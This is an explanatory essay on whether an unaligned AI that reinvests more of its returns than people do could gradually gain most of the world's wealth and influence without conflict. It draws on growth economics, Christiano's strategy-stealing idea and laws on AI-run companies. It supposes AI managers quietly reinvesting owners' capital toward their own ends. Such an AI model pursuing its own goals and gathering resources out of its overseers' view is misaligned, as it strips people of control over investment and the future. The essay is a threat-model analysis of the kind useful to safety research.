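# Patience, consumption and reinvestment: could humanity's share of wealth erode slowly in favour of unaligned AI?

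## How could people lose their share of wealth without any conflict?

People could lose their share of wealth to an unaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals other than those of the people it should serve, even if it never steals, deceives or uses force. Suppose it obeys the law, owns or manages some property, invests at the going rate, and spends a smaller fraction of its returns than people spend of theirs. Its share of the world's wealth then rises every year. Eventually it holds most of the total, though people may be much richer than they are now.

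In 2019, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their users intend), considered a world where unaligned AI holds 1% of all resources and people hold the other 99%. He hoped the final division would be the same, because people could use whatever plan the AI follows to turn its 1% into lasting influence with each 1% of theirs, provided they have equally capable AI systems that act on their behalf. He called this strategy-stealing, a term from game theory. He wanted people to keep "flexible influence", meaning resources and power whose use they can decide later.

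Spending is a hard case for this argument. An AI that cares only about what it will own in a thousand years can reinvest everything it earns. People can do the same only by not spending, but spending on food, houses, travel and children is much of what they want wealth for. Simple arithmetic shows how this difference could steadily reduce people's share of wealth, though Christiano thought it might give the AI only a one-time advantage.

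### The basic law

An owner's wealth share is the fraction of all wealth that the owner holds. The wealth ratio is human wealth divided by AI wealth, so a ratio of 99 to 1 means a human share of 99%. The ratio is easier to calculate with because, unlike the share, it changes by the same percentage every year under steady conditions.

A fortune grows if its return exceeds its owner's spending rate and shrinks if the spending rate is higher. The return, r, is what a unit of wealth earns in a year after inflation. The spending rate, c, is the year's consumption as a fraction of wealth. Somebody who has 100, earns 5 and spends 3 ends the year with 102, so the fortune has grown by r minus c, or 2%. The saving rate, by contrast, is the fraction of *income* that the owner does not consume, here 2 out of 5, or 40%. One reason to spend early is time preference, ρ, the yearly rate at which an owner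 discounts future well-being. An owner with a ρ of 2% values a pleasure due next year about 2% less than the same pleasure today. A patient owner has a low ρ and, other things equal, spends less now.

Apply the rule to both sides and divide:

next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + r − c for people) ÷ (1 + r − c for the AI)

When the rates are a few percent, the ratio therefore changes each year by roughly the difference between the two growth rates. If both sides earn the same return r, it cancels, and the change depends only on the gap between their spending rates.

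Now put in numbers. Both sides earn 5%, people spend 3% of their wealth a year, and the AI spends nothing. Human wealth grows at 2%, AI wealth at 5%, and the ratio shrinks at 3% a year. To reach parity it has to fall by a factor of 99, which takes ln(99) ÷ 0.03 = 4.595 ÷ 0.03, or about 153 years. (That is for continuous compounding. If returns arrive once a year the answer is closer to 159.) Set total wealth at the start to 100 and the path looks like this:

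| Year | Human wealth | AI wealth | Human share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 50 | 269 | 12 | 96% |
| 100 | 732 | 148 | 83% |
| 153 | 2,110 | 2,100 | 50% |
| 200 | 5,400 | 22,000 | 20% |
| 300 | 40,000 | 3,270,000 | 1% |

People's share of wealth falls by about three percentage points in the first fifty years, which could easily be mistaken for noise, and by 46 points in the next hundred or so, even though the ratio of human to AI wealth falls at 3% a year throughout.

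The starting point matters less than the spending gap. If the AI begins with a tenth as much, at 999 to 1, parity comes after about 230 years, 77 years later than from 99 to 1. If the ratio starts at 99 to 1 but people spend 1% of their wealth a year instead of 3%, parity takes about 460 years. A single splurge does little harm. If people spent a tenth of everything they owned in one year and then saved as much as the AI, the ratio would drop from 99 to about 89 and stay there, leaving them with 98.9% of wealth. But a gap that recurs every year compounds, and even a tiny one takes nearly the whole share if it lasts long enough.

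Because the return cancels, an economic boom alone does not change the date. People who earn 15% and still spend 3% of their wealth reach parity in the same 153 years, though they are far richer by then. The date does change if people save a fixed share of their income. Someone who always consumes three-fifths of income spends 3% of wealth when the return is 5%, but 12% when the return is 20%. Their wealth then grows 12 percentage points a year more slowly than the AI's, and parity comes in about 38 years. The date therefore depends heavily on whether people keep raising their spending in step with their income once they are very rich.

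The example also leaves out wages. Most people today pay for what they consume out of their wages, so they can spend without drawing on their wealth. Subtracting wages from consumption before calculating c corrects for this. The uncorrected version fits best after full automation, when machines can do, or closely replace, all the work that now earns people a wage, and people live off what they own.

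### Richer, with a smaller share

In year 153 people have about twenty-one times the wealth they started with. It is fair to ask what they have lost.

As their share of wealth falls, people can buy a smaller share of anything in fixed supply, such as land. If every owner bids the same fraction of their wealth for land, people get 99% of it at the start and half of it in year 153. By then total wealth has risen about 42-fold and the price of land has risen with it, so a fortune that grew 21-fold buys half as much land as before, though it buys 21 times as many of the goods that factories can make more of.

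How much this hurts people depends on whether the AI wants the same scarce things they do. A system with no use for a sea view will not bid up the price of beaches, but it would still need energy. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that an AI agent needs resources whatever its goal, including money, energy and, above all, compute, the processing capacity it runs on. On that view, the bidding would be strongest for electricity and the sites and materials that produce it, which people need too.

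Share of wealth also matters because it gives influence over later decisions. Owners choose what to build, which research to fund and, eventually, how to use resources that nobody has reached yet. If most of what matters lies in the distant future, and its value depends on who directs those resources, then a fall in humanity's share from 99% to 50% loses about half of that value, however comfortable people are in the meantime.

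Many people would not be persuaded by this. If the concern is how well human beings live, a twenty-one-fold gain is excellent, and the AI's larger gain does not reduce it. Wealth is also not the same as power. Where people vote and AI systems do not, an AI with half the wealth has no seat in parliament. The usual reply is that money influences politics anyway. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears companies without humans that lobby politicians and sue people in court.

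The underlying disagreement is about whether extra resources eventually stop adding to what a person values. They very likely do for personal comfort, but they may not for someone who wants as many good lives as the universe can support. If they never stop adding value, share of wealth is almost all that matters to that person.

### What the argument takes for granted

The arithmetic rests on four premises. The first is that property rights hold, so neither side steals, confiscates or fights. The second is that both sides can buy the same investments, which is why r cancelled; if the AI invests better than people do, the ratio falls faster than the spending gap alone implies. The third is that the AI saves more than people do, which many economists and alignment researchers would dispute. The fourth is that AI systems can own assets, or at least control them. Christiano's scenario assumes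 the AI already has its 1%, but in 2026 an AI could not easily hold even that much in its own name.

### Who holds the title in 2026

Owning things generally requires legal personhood, the recognised ability to bear rights and obligations. Brakel, who works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that opposes personhood for AI, separates a "thin" version from a "thick" one. Companies have the thin kind, which lets them own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Citizens have the thick kind, which adds the vote and free speech. The erosion argument requires only the thin kind, because an AI could compound its wealth at 5% without being able to vote.

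At present AI systems do not have even that, and the law generally treats them as tools. The D.C. Circuit, an American appeals court, came close to the question in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), where a computer scientist had named his image-making program as the author of a picture. Judge Millett wrote that "Machines do not have property". She reasoned that the Copyright Act gives an author the copyright as soon as the work exists, so something that cannot own property cannot be an author under the Act. She was interpreting one statute and largely assumed that machines cannot own property, so the case is weak authority on AI ownership in general.

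The easier route is through a company, which is already a legal person, though the rules on who can run one vary. Delaware, where much of corporate America is incorporated, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, as Arbel and colleagues note. The rules for other kinds of company are looser. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, recall Nay's 2023 argument that the law of several states does not clearly stop an AI agent from running a company with no person in charge. Nay has a commercial interest in the question because his firm, Norm Ai, leads the Delaware project, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

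BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog, claims that an AI agent has already obtained a tax number for a limited liability company, opened an insured bank account and set up a crypto wallet. Vendors have an incentive to exaggerate such stories. Even if this one is true, the bank account is in the company's name, not the agent's.

Delaware's proposal would make the arrangement official by creating the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, with an AI agent as its manager and a single member, either a person or another company, who supplies the capital. At the agent's direction, an AIC could hold and sell property, take on debts and go to court, but it could not engage in banking. Officials would admit each AIC to a supervised trial and could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a late-November review by the law firm Fasken,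 confirms that an AIC could own property in its own name without directors or employees, and reports that the draft is waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027. Critics doubt that anyone needs AICs. Christopher Bruner, a professor of business law at the University of Georgia, complained in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* that the state has no overall plan for the damage such companies could do.

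Argentina may be the first country to allow "non-human corporations". President Javier Milei announced a bill for them in June 2026. El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026) describes the bill as granting legal personality to AI, and says it was still in committee in late September. Corporate lawyers interpret the bill more narrowly in CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans*. They say the new "automated company" would need no employees but would need a human administrator to oversee it. On their reading, the company is the legal person and the AI is something it uses.

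Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, points out that both states recognise corporations as legal persons, so a ban on AI personhood does not obviously stop an AI from running a company that owns things. Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property, managing bank accounts and serving as company executives, according to Fox News' 2025 report *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. Public opinion seems to lean the same way. In a June 2026 poll that Brakel cites, 77% of registered voters wanted AI always to remain a tool under human control, and 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

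In the near term, the realistic case is that AIs control wealth without owning it. The "A-corp" proposed by Arbel and colleagues, for example, would have human owners and AI managers. A statistician would count its wealth as human, but the erosion argument depends on who decides whether to reinvest the income, and for what purpose. If the owners never look at the accounts and the AI manager reinvests everything toward its own ends, the human share is smaller than the official figures show.

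An attentive owner can slow the company's growth by taking out dividends and spending them, just as people's spending slows the growth of their own wealth. If owners drew 1% a year from the AI's holdings in the earlier example, with all else equal, the gap in growth rates would shrink from three percentage points to two, and the AI's holdings would equal people's after about 230 years instead of 153.

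## Why do growth models give all capital to the most patient owner?

The arithmetic so far held the return and both spending rates fixed, but economists who model growth let all three change. Each owner chooses how much to spend based on the return, which may fall as everyone's savings accumulate. In the standard version, the most patient owner ends up with every machine and building, a more extreme outcome than a slow decline in people's share. Everyone else still earns a wage, so how well they live depends heavily on whether wages last.

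### Ramsey's two classes

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyment, so he began with zero time preference. He also assumed that enjoyment has a maximum, which he called Bliss. Even without discounting, a nation should not save everything, because saving more brings Bliss closer but makes life poorer in the meantime. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300 of it, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

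Ramsey's "A Mathematical Theory of Saving" (1928) ends by considering families that differ in patience. Each family in effect lives forever and has its own rate of time preference, ρ, while all face the same return, r. A family whose ρ is below r gains by waiting, so it spends modestly at first and its consumption rises every year. A family whose ρ is above r lives well at first, uses up its capital, then borrows, and its consumption falls until it can barely survive after paying the interest. The economy reaches equilibrium only when every family's consumption is constant. Patient families' consumption stops rising only at bliss, the highest attainable level of enjoyment, and impatient families' consumption stops falling only at subsistence. Society therefore ends up in two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

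Ramsey's table of incomes puts Bliss at £5,000 a year. If ten families in a hundred are thrifty and reach Bliss, while the other ninety live on £150, the lowest income in the table, the ten receive £50,000 of a total £63,500, or 79%. Their share stops there because they don't want any more income.

Several thrifty families can stay at Bliss together only because each has a ceiling at which it stops saving. An owner with no ceiling and more patience than any of them would keep saving after they stopped, and the return on capital would keep falling. Once it fell below the ρ of the families at Bliss, they would become improvident by Ramsey's definition and start to run down their wealth. An unaligned AI with a use for unlimited resources could be such an owner.

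Ramsey wrote that an economy might need centuries to reach this equilibrium, or might approach it without ever reaching it.

### Becker's proof

Ramsey sketched this result, and the proof economists usually cite came half a century later, in Robert Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). Becker's households have no Bliss level, each earns a wage, and none can borrow against future wages. In the long run, the household with the lowest rate of time preference owns all the capital and the rest live on their wages.

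Suppose three households have time preferences of 2%, 4% and 6%, and the return on capital starts at 7%. All three want their consumption to rise over time, so all three save. Their saving adds machines, but the number of workers stays the same, so each new machine earns a little less than the one before and the return drifts down. Once it is below 6%, the least patient household wants its consumption to fall over time, so it spends more than its income and runs down its assets. When the assets are gone, it would like to borrow but cannot, so it spends its whole wage every year. The 4% household does the same after the return drops below 4%. The 2% household buys what the other two sell.

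The return on capital settles at 2%, the lowest time preference in the economy. At 3%, the most patient household would still be adding capital, which would push the return down. At 1%, every household would be running down its capital, and the growing scarcity would push the return up. At 2%, the most patient household stops saving and spends all of its income. A small difference in patience is enough for one household to end up with all the capital, though it would take far longer if that household had a time preference of 3.9% and all the others 4%.

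The result depends on the return falling as capital accumulates. The economist Takashi Hayashi contrasts this with the case where the return stays constant. There, the wealth of households with a ρ below the return grows without limit, while the wealth of the others shrinks towards nothing or bare subsistence. Several patient owners can keep getting richer, but at different speeds, so the one whose wealth grows fastest still ends up with nearly all of the total.

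If the most patient owner in Becker's economy were an AI, people's share of capital would go to zero, but their share of income would not. The capital share, the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital, has historically stayed between 20% and 40% in rich countries, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay the economist Philip Trammell wrote with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the winter of 2025–26. On those figures, an AI that owned all the capital would collect at most 40% of income, and workers would receive the rest. That would be bad for anyone who cares who directs investment, but people would be far from destitute.

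### When capital alone drives growth

Suppose instead that the return never falls, because machines can build and run more machines without workers. How fast does each owner's fortune then grow?

Suppose an owner puts off one unit of consumption for a year. The unit grows to 1 + r, but the owner discounts next year's well-being by ρ, so the net gain from waiting is about r − ρ. The owner does best by shifting consumption into the future until the value of an extra unit falls by r − ρ each year. Ramsey had already derived this equation.

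Curvature, θ, turns this into a growth rate. It is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit falls when consumption rises by 1%. With θ = 1, someone who doubles their consumption gets half as much out of the next pound. With θ = 2 they get a quarter as much. For the value of an extra unit to fall by r − ρ a year, consumption has to grow at

growth = (r − ρ) ÷ θ

When all income comes from capital at a constant return, the best plan is to spend the same fraction of wealth every year, so wealth grows at this rate too. Wealth also grows at r − c, where c is the spending rate. Put the two together and

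c = r − (r − ρ) ÷ θ

Ramsey gave the same result in a different form, as a constant ratio of saving to spending.

With a return of 30%, a time preference of 2% and θ = 1, an owner's wealth grows at 28% a year and the owner spends 2% of it each year. If only θ changes, from 1 to 2, growth halves to 14% and spending rises to 16%. The second owner is as patient as the first but spends eight times as large a fraction of their wealth. The table adds a third owner, C, who is very impatient and values a pleasure ten years away at less than 40% of the same pleasure today.

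| Owner | ρ | θ | Spends at r = 5% | Grows at r = 5% | Spends at r = 30% | Grows at r = 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2% | 1 | 2% | 3% | 2% | 28% |
| B | 2% | 2 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 16% | 14% |
| C | 10% | 1 | 10% | −5% | 10% | 20% |

At a return of 5%, B's fortune grows while C's shrinks. Their fortunes grow at the same rate when the return is 18%, and at 30% impatient C outgrows patient B. B expects to be much richer soon, and with θ = 2 the extra wealth will add little, so B has less reason to save now. An owner with θ = 1 spends a fraction ρ of its wealth whatever the return. Such an owner would need a time preference of 16% to spend as large a share as B does at 30%.

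An economic boom widens the AI's lead in growth rate over people if people have higher curvature, but not if the two differ only in patience. If the AI has a ρ of zero, people have a ρ of 2%, and both have θ = 1, the gap is two points at any return, and people's share of wealth falls from 99% to half in about 230 years. If people resemble B and the AI resembles A, the gap is 1.5 points at a return of 5%, which brings parity after about 306 years, and 14 points at a return of 30%, which brings parity after 33 years. So the earlier finding that a boom does not change the date of parity holds if people differ from the AI only in patience, but fails if the value they place on extra wealth also falls faster than the AI's as they get richer.

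In the extreme case, θ = 0 and the owner values the millionth unit of resources as much as the first. The spending formula breaks down well before that. With r at 30% and ρ at 2%, it gives negative spending for any θ below about 0.93. An owner with θ that low always gains by waiting another year, so it never starts to consume while the returns last.

Trammell thinks returns under full automation would probably be many times higher than 5%, but the figure depends on what the return is measured in. When Patel brought up investments that pay 30% in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a June 2026 interview, Trammell replied that one robot might turn into a hundred within a year, a return of nearly 10,000% counted in robots. If the price of robots collapsed at the same time, the investor could buy far less of anything else with them. The r in the formulas is the return measured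 in whatever the owner consumes. For somebody who mainly wants concert tickets and a house by the sea, it could be modest even while robot factories double every few months. An AI that wants compute or energy would get a different r from the same investment, and probably a higher one.

### Ways out of the result

No real country looks like Becker's steady state, and economists have found several assumptions that avoid it.

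In a 1984 paper on growth with many consumers, Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey assume that impatience rises with wealth. A household that gets richer becomes less patient until its ρ equals the return, then stops accumulating. A household that gets poorer becomes more patient and stops running down its assets. Everybody ends up with some capital, and the naturally thrifty hold more. This assumption is strange, though, because it makes the rich discount the future more heavily than the poor, and Trammell points out that the rich have tended to save more.

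Impatience that rises with wealth would also help people less if the AI did not share the trait. Suppose the AI's impatience stays at 2% however much it owns. If the return falls as capital accumulates, it still settles at 2%, and people keep the amount of wealth at which their own ρ is 2%, which may be small. If the return stays high, human wealth stops growing once ρ has risen to r, while the AI's wealth keeps growing, so people's share shrinks towards zero.

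Limits on borrowing protect wages. Ramsey's improvident families fall to subsistence because they can borrow against their future income and must then pay interest forever. Becker's impatient households cannot borrow against theirs, so they keep the whole wage. Bankruptcy law has a similar effect in practice. These protections alone leave impatient households with no capital, but in real life people who cannot borrow and do not know what they will earn next year keep some savings as a buffer, even if they are impatient.

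Population growth can also let less patient people hold capital. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, by Bouché and Pakhnin, models an economy in which new people keep arriving who own nothing, and existing owners do not plan for them. Less patient people hold capital in some of the model's equilibria, probably because a growing workforce keeps capital scarce, which holds the return above the lowest ρ and makes saving worthwhile for the next most patient as well. Bouché and Pakhnin prove that there is a single stationary equilibrium when capital and labour are substitutes, but the most patient can still own everything in it.

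A tax that rises with wealth is another way out, and it depends more on politics than on anyone's preferences. The other ways out, except for the change in impatience, all depend on people having wages, and the case for worrying about AI is that those wages may not last.

### Why accumulation has corrected itself so far

Trammell compares the owners of capital to the owners of wells in a desert. Any one owner can earn more by digging another well. But if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls so far that their combined income is lower than when they started, even though they have many times as much water to sell. The gains go to everyone who drinks the water.

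Whether capital behaves like the water depends on how easily it can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using machines. If firms respond by raising the number of machines per worker by less than 1%, the elasticity is below one, and capital and labour are complements. If they raise it by more than 1%, the two are substitutes. The table shows what happens in the textbook version when the capital stock doubles, the number of workers stays the same, and capital begins with a third of all income.

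| Effect of doubling capital | Elasticity 0.5 (complements) | Elasticity 2 (substitutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output | +20% | +30% |
| Return per unit of capital | −64% | −20% |
| Total income of capital owners | −28% | +61% |
| Wages | +44% | +14% |
| Capital share of income | 33% → 20% | 33% → 41% |

When capital and labour are complements, additional saving by patient owners enriches workers. When the two are substitutes, it benefits the savers as a group, and their share of income rises towards 100% as they keep saving.

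The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that capital has long been able to replace labour easily, so the rich pull ahead unless wars or taxes interrupt them. Trammell and most economists think he was wrong about the past. The best evidence is probably a review by Knoblach and colleagues (2019) of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Oberfield and Raval (2021) studied individual firms and industries and also found that the return to capital falls quickly as capital accumulates. Bentolila and Saint-Paul (2003) found that, among countries at the technological frontier, capital tends to receive a smaller share of income where there is more capital per worker.

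Two further arguments do not depend on estimates. First, if robots were equivalent to workers, a firm with a hundred workers and a thousand robots would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1% more efficient as from making the workers 1% more efficient. In fact most innovation has gone into saving labour, which Daron Acemoglu (2003) took as a sign that labour is the bottleneck in production. Second, growth has been roughly steady in the leading economies for centuries. If capital could already accumulate without running short of workers, each improvement in technology would have raised the growth rate permanently, and growth would have accelerated.

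Trammell writes that Piketty's evidence for his view is a single episode. In the middle of the twentieth century, Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before or since. If capital and labour were complements, the capital share should have risen, but it dipped. Both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, which may explain the dip. Matthew Rognlie (2014) questioned whether capital and its share fell together. After he allowed for depreciation and the changing price of capital goods, and left out housing, they moved in opposite directions, as they should if capital and labour are complements.

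More recent numbers are harder to interpret. Trammell mentions an American capital share as high as 44% in private business outside farming, well above the old range. Alex Imas, who directs work on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind and is a professor at the University of Chicago, replied in Patel's interview that statisticians have changed their accounting over the past few decades. He cited a paper by Atkinson in which labour's share has not fallen under constant accounting.

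All of this evidence comes from economies that needed workers. It is quite strong evidence that capital and labour were complements in the past, but we can infer little from it about full automation, because that would mean a different elasticity of substitution between them. Trammell's definition also requires capital to be abundant.

With complements, the return falls towards zero as capital accumulates, so it eventually meets the time preference of the most patient owner, and saving stops where Becker said it would. With substitutes, the return falls only to a floor, which is a third of its starting level in the example with an elasticity of 2. If the floor, after wear and tear, is above the time preference of the most patient owner, that owner never stops saving, the economy never reaches Becker's resting point, and each fortune's growth depends on the formulas for ρ and θ.

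Trammell concludes that after full automation nearly everything would eventually belong to those who start out richest, save most and invest for the long run. If all owners saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same taxes and suffered no shocks, income inequality would stabilise, though at a very high level. It would instead grow without limit because some owners persistently save more, or earn higher returns, than others.

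He has some doubt about his own account because he suspects that a steady arrival of new goods could slow or even block the acceleration of growth that standard theory predicts for such an economy. He thinks a permanent block is unlikely.

### Could wages still protect people?

The main reply is that people will keep paying for things *because* a person makes them. Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. He thinks the usual example, the ballerina, is misleading because it makes the sector sound tiny. A doctor's work includes insurance forms, phone calls to drug companies and talking to patients. If machines took over everything except the talking, and patients would pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person, medicine would belong to the relational sector too.

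In one of Imas's experiments, people bid real money for an art print. When they heard that only one copy existed, they offered much more for a human-made print than for an AI-made one. When they heard that there would be 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped a lot and the price of the AI-made one did not change. Imas takes this to mean that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist, and that they already thought of the AI's print as a commodity. If he is right, the premium for human work is real but fragile, since it shrank when the print became less exclusive. He says nobody has the data to tell how many jobs would earn such a premium.

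Whether the relational sector could hold up labour's share of income depends on how quickly people tire of everything else. If people soon had all the automated goods they wanted, the prices of those goods would fall faster than their quantities rose, and most spending could shift to human services. Something like this has happened to computing. The number of transistors has multiplied enormously, while the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling, according to a result by the economist Chad Jones that Patel cites. Patel adds that this may now have reversed, because renting an H100, an Nvidia chip for AI, costs more than it did three years ago, even though better chips have come out since.

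Trammell does not expect the shift to human services to happen, though he allows that it could. He imagines a Mongolian economist in the distant past who hears that machines will one day be abundant. Knowing only horses, yurts and yogurt, the economist might have predicted that people would soon have enough of these goods and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Imas agrees that a fast enough flow of new machine-made goods would take labour's share to zero.

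Machines have not yet fully replaced people in making anything. When Trammell counts labour across the whole supply chain, including the labour that made the machines, capital accounts for only about half the value of even American computers and electronics. He expects that share to reach 100% for at least some goods.

Even if many people prefer human company and human-made things, those who do not, and who always want more capital, will save more. Over time they will own most of the wealth, and nearly all of their spending will go on machines, so the economy's capital share will approach the capital share of their spending. Imas answered that human preferences do not usually work that way, because people reach a point where they have enough, and the rich have historically spent a lot on winning admiration, for example by funding libraries. He replied "I have nothing to say about that" to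 the suggestion that a few exceptions might be enough to decide the outcome. He also saw no reason to expect AI systems with their own interests to prefer dealing with humans.

That last point limits what the relational sector can do for people as a group. When one person pays another for a music lesson, the money stays with people, but if AI systems never buy lessons, humanity as a whole earns nothing from them. The sector does slow the erosion. Suppose people spend 3% of their wealth a year and half of that pays for one another's work. Only the other half reduces humanity's wealth, so the net spending rate is 1.5%, and an AI that spends nothing reaches parity after 306 years instead of 153.

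People might also earn some wages by selling ordinary labour to AI-owned firms. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) argued that these wages might be too low to live on if machines can replace human workers in every task. Such machines add to the supply of labour, and may multiply faster than railways or factories can. In his formula, if labour accounts for 60% of output and its supply grows tenfold while everything else stays the same, wages fall by 60%. In the longer run people and machines can build more factories, but they cannot make more land, and this shortage lowers wages, though only weakly at first. If natural resources account for 5% of output, roughly their share of income today, expanding labour and capital a million-fold halves wages, and one doubling of productivity would make up for it. But Barnett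 argues that productivity cannot double forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10 to the power of 129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

He guessed that there was a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. The 20-year figure depends heavily on how fast AI multiplies compared with the factories and roads it needs. His argument against relying on comparative advantage, the principle that both sides gain if each specialises in what it gives up least to produce, is sounder than his odds. The principle shows that people would still have something worth selling to much more capable machines, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum price. When wages fell below subsistence in the past, workers starved and the shortage of labour pushed wages up again. Machines that need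 less energy than a human body would keep working at wages below that level.

Barnett adds that people need not starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. But any dividends they spend count in full towards c.

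## Does selection favour patience, in nature and in markets?

The growth models take differences in patience between owners as given and predict who ends up with the capital. They don't explain where those differences come from or whether competition widens them. Biologists and economists have studied both questions, mostly in people. AI systems that compete for resources would also undergo a kind of selection, but without some of the limits on it in humans, such as death and imperfect inheritance.

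### What rate would natural selection give people?

The anthropologist Alan Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, considered a gene that makes a mother save for her daughter. The mother gives up a little food now and invests it. Her daughter gets the proceeds a generation later, when she is as old as her mother was when she saved. Because both are the same age when they forgo or receive the food, it does as much for the survival and future children of one as of the other. But the daughter has only a one in two chance of carrying the mother's gene, so the gene breaks even only if the food has doubled in the meantime. In a growing population it has to more than double, because each later birth is a smaller part of the total. If T is the length of a generation and n is population growth, then

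break-even interest rate = ln(2) ÷ T + n

Rogers took T to be 28.9 years, from records of Taiwan in 1906, and n to be about zero, since the human population hardly grew for most of its history. That gives 2.4% a year. He argued that people's time preferences should have evolved to match, and that the long-term interest rate, after inflation, should therefore be near 2%, which is roughly what economists find.

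The economists Arthur Robson and Balázs Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, liked the method but showed that Rogers's 2% does not follow. A mother of 20 who saves for her newborn daughter waits 20 years for the daughter to reach her own age, so the food must earn about 3.5% a year to double. A mother of 30 waits 30 years and needs only 2.3%. No single interest rate makes both break even, so most of these transfers will not happen, and other kinds of saving will set the rate. In their example, parents save only for newborns, who use the proceeds while still younger than the parents were when they saved. The return that justifies this depends on how much extra food improves survival at each age, and nobody knows that for prehistoric people. Rogers also valued all children equally, though a child who inherits savings has better prospects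 than a sibling who does not, and he ignored the chance that the child dies before the savings arrive.

One part of his argument still holds after the correction. A child's gain is worth only half as much to a parent's genes as the parent's own gain, because the child carries only half of them. Rogers pointed out that *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, by Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart (1990), had left this out by treating parents and children as genetically identical. Hansson and Stuart found that selection favours agents who act as if they give the well-being per head of every future generation the same weight as their own. Such agents save at the "golden rule" rate, which gives the highest consumption that every generation can enjoy. The economist Jason Collins notes in *Natural selection and saving* (2013) that rich Western countries save much less than this. Either selection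 has not had the effect that Hansson and Stuart predicted, or something in their model is wrong for humans, and the assumption that parents and children are genetically identical is an obvious candidate.

Danger is another possible explanation for impatience. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Larry Samuelson, 2008; final version 2009) starts with somebody who puts off having a child for a year. Everyone else's descendants multiply during that year, and the person may die before having the child. Selection should therefore produce a discount rate equal to population growth plus the death rate. But long-run population growth was about zero, and yearly death rates among hunter-gatherers run from 1% for ten-year-olds to 4% for sixty-year-olds. This predicts much lower discount rates than the 12% to 20% found in some studies of living people.

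Robson and Samuelson's explanation is that some risks hit everybody at once. Suppose a population grows by 2% in an ordinary year, 2% of people die in that year, and about once in 36 years a famine halves the population. Its long-run growth is zero. The famine does as much damage to the descendants of people who had children early as to those of people who waited, so the disadvantage of waiting is still 4% a year. Adding the long-run growth rate to the ordinary death rate would give only 2%, and counting the famine deaths as well would give about 3.4%.

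This explains part of the gap, but probably not most of it. For shared disasters alone to produce a discount rate of 12%, the population would have to grow by about 10% a year between disasters, which is faster than human births allow. Later models differ even on how patience should change with age. Rogers predicted that young adults would discount most steeply. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, found that the young may be "too impatient" and the old "too patient", while *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* concludes that discount rates are probably U-shaped over a lifetime.

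So biology gives no reliable number for human patience, and it only partly supports the idea that selection favours patience. In these models, a resource matters only for the descendants it leads to. Selection favours waiting when waiting produces more descendants, but in a fast-growing population it favours having children early. For an owner of capital, reinvesting is the equivalent of having children, so selection works against spending on things like holidays, whether the owner spends out of impatience or for some other reason.

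### Which investors survive?

Economists have long argued that markets weed out people who predict badly, since they lose money to people who predict well. Lawrence Blume and David Easley examined this idea in *Evolution and Market Behavior* (1992), using a model in which each investor saves a fixed fraction of their wealth and divides it among several assets. If they all save the same fraction, the investor whose portfolio grows fastest on average ends up with nearly all the wealth (the Kelly rule describes that portfolio). That investor need not have the most accurate beliefs, because the wealth of an accurate but timid investor can grow more slowly than that of a bold one who is somewhat wrong.

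In Alvaro Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), investors choose how much to save as well as what to buy. If they are equally patient, those who predict accurately prosper most, whatever their attitude to risk. A cautious investor earns less but can make up for it by saving more.

Blume and Easley combined patience and accuracy in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). Suppose owners can trade claims on every possible event, such as £100 if next year is dry. Each owner buys a claim until its price equals the value of the extra consumption, multiplied by the probability the owner gives to the event and reduced by the owner's time preference. All owners face the same prices. After many years, the owners who consume most are those who discounted least and gave the highest probabilities to what actually happened. Over time only one number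 matters for each owner:

survival index = time preference + average yearly penalty for wrong beliefs

Only owners with the lowest index keep a lasting share. The penalty is the average difference between the logarithm of the true probability of what happens and the logarithm of the probability the owner gave it. Suppose an event happens in 60% of years and an owner thinks the odds are even. The penalty is 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5), or about 2% a year. An owner with this mistaken belief and a time preference of 1% does as well in the long run as one who knows the true odds and has a time preference of 3%.

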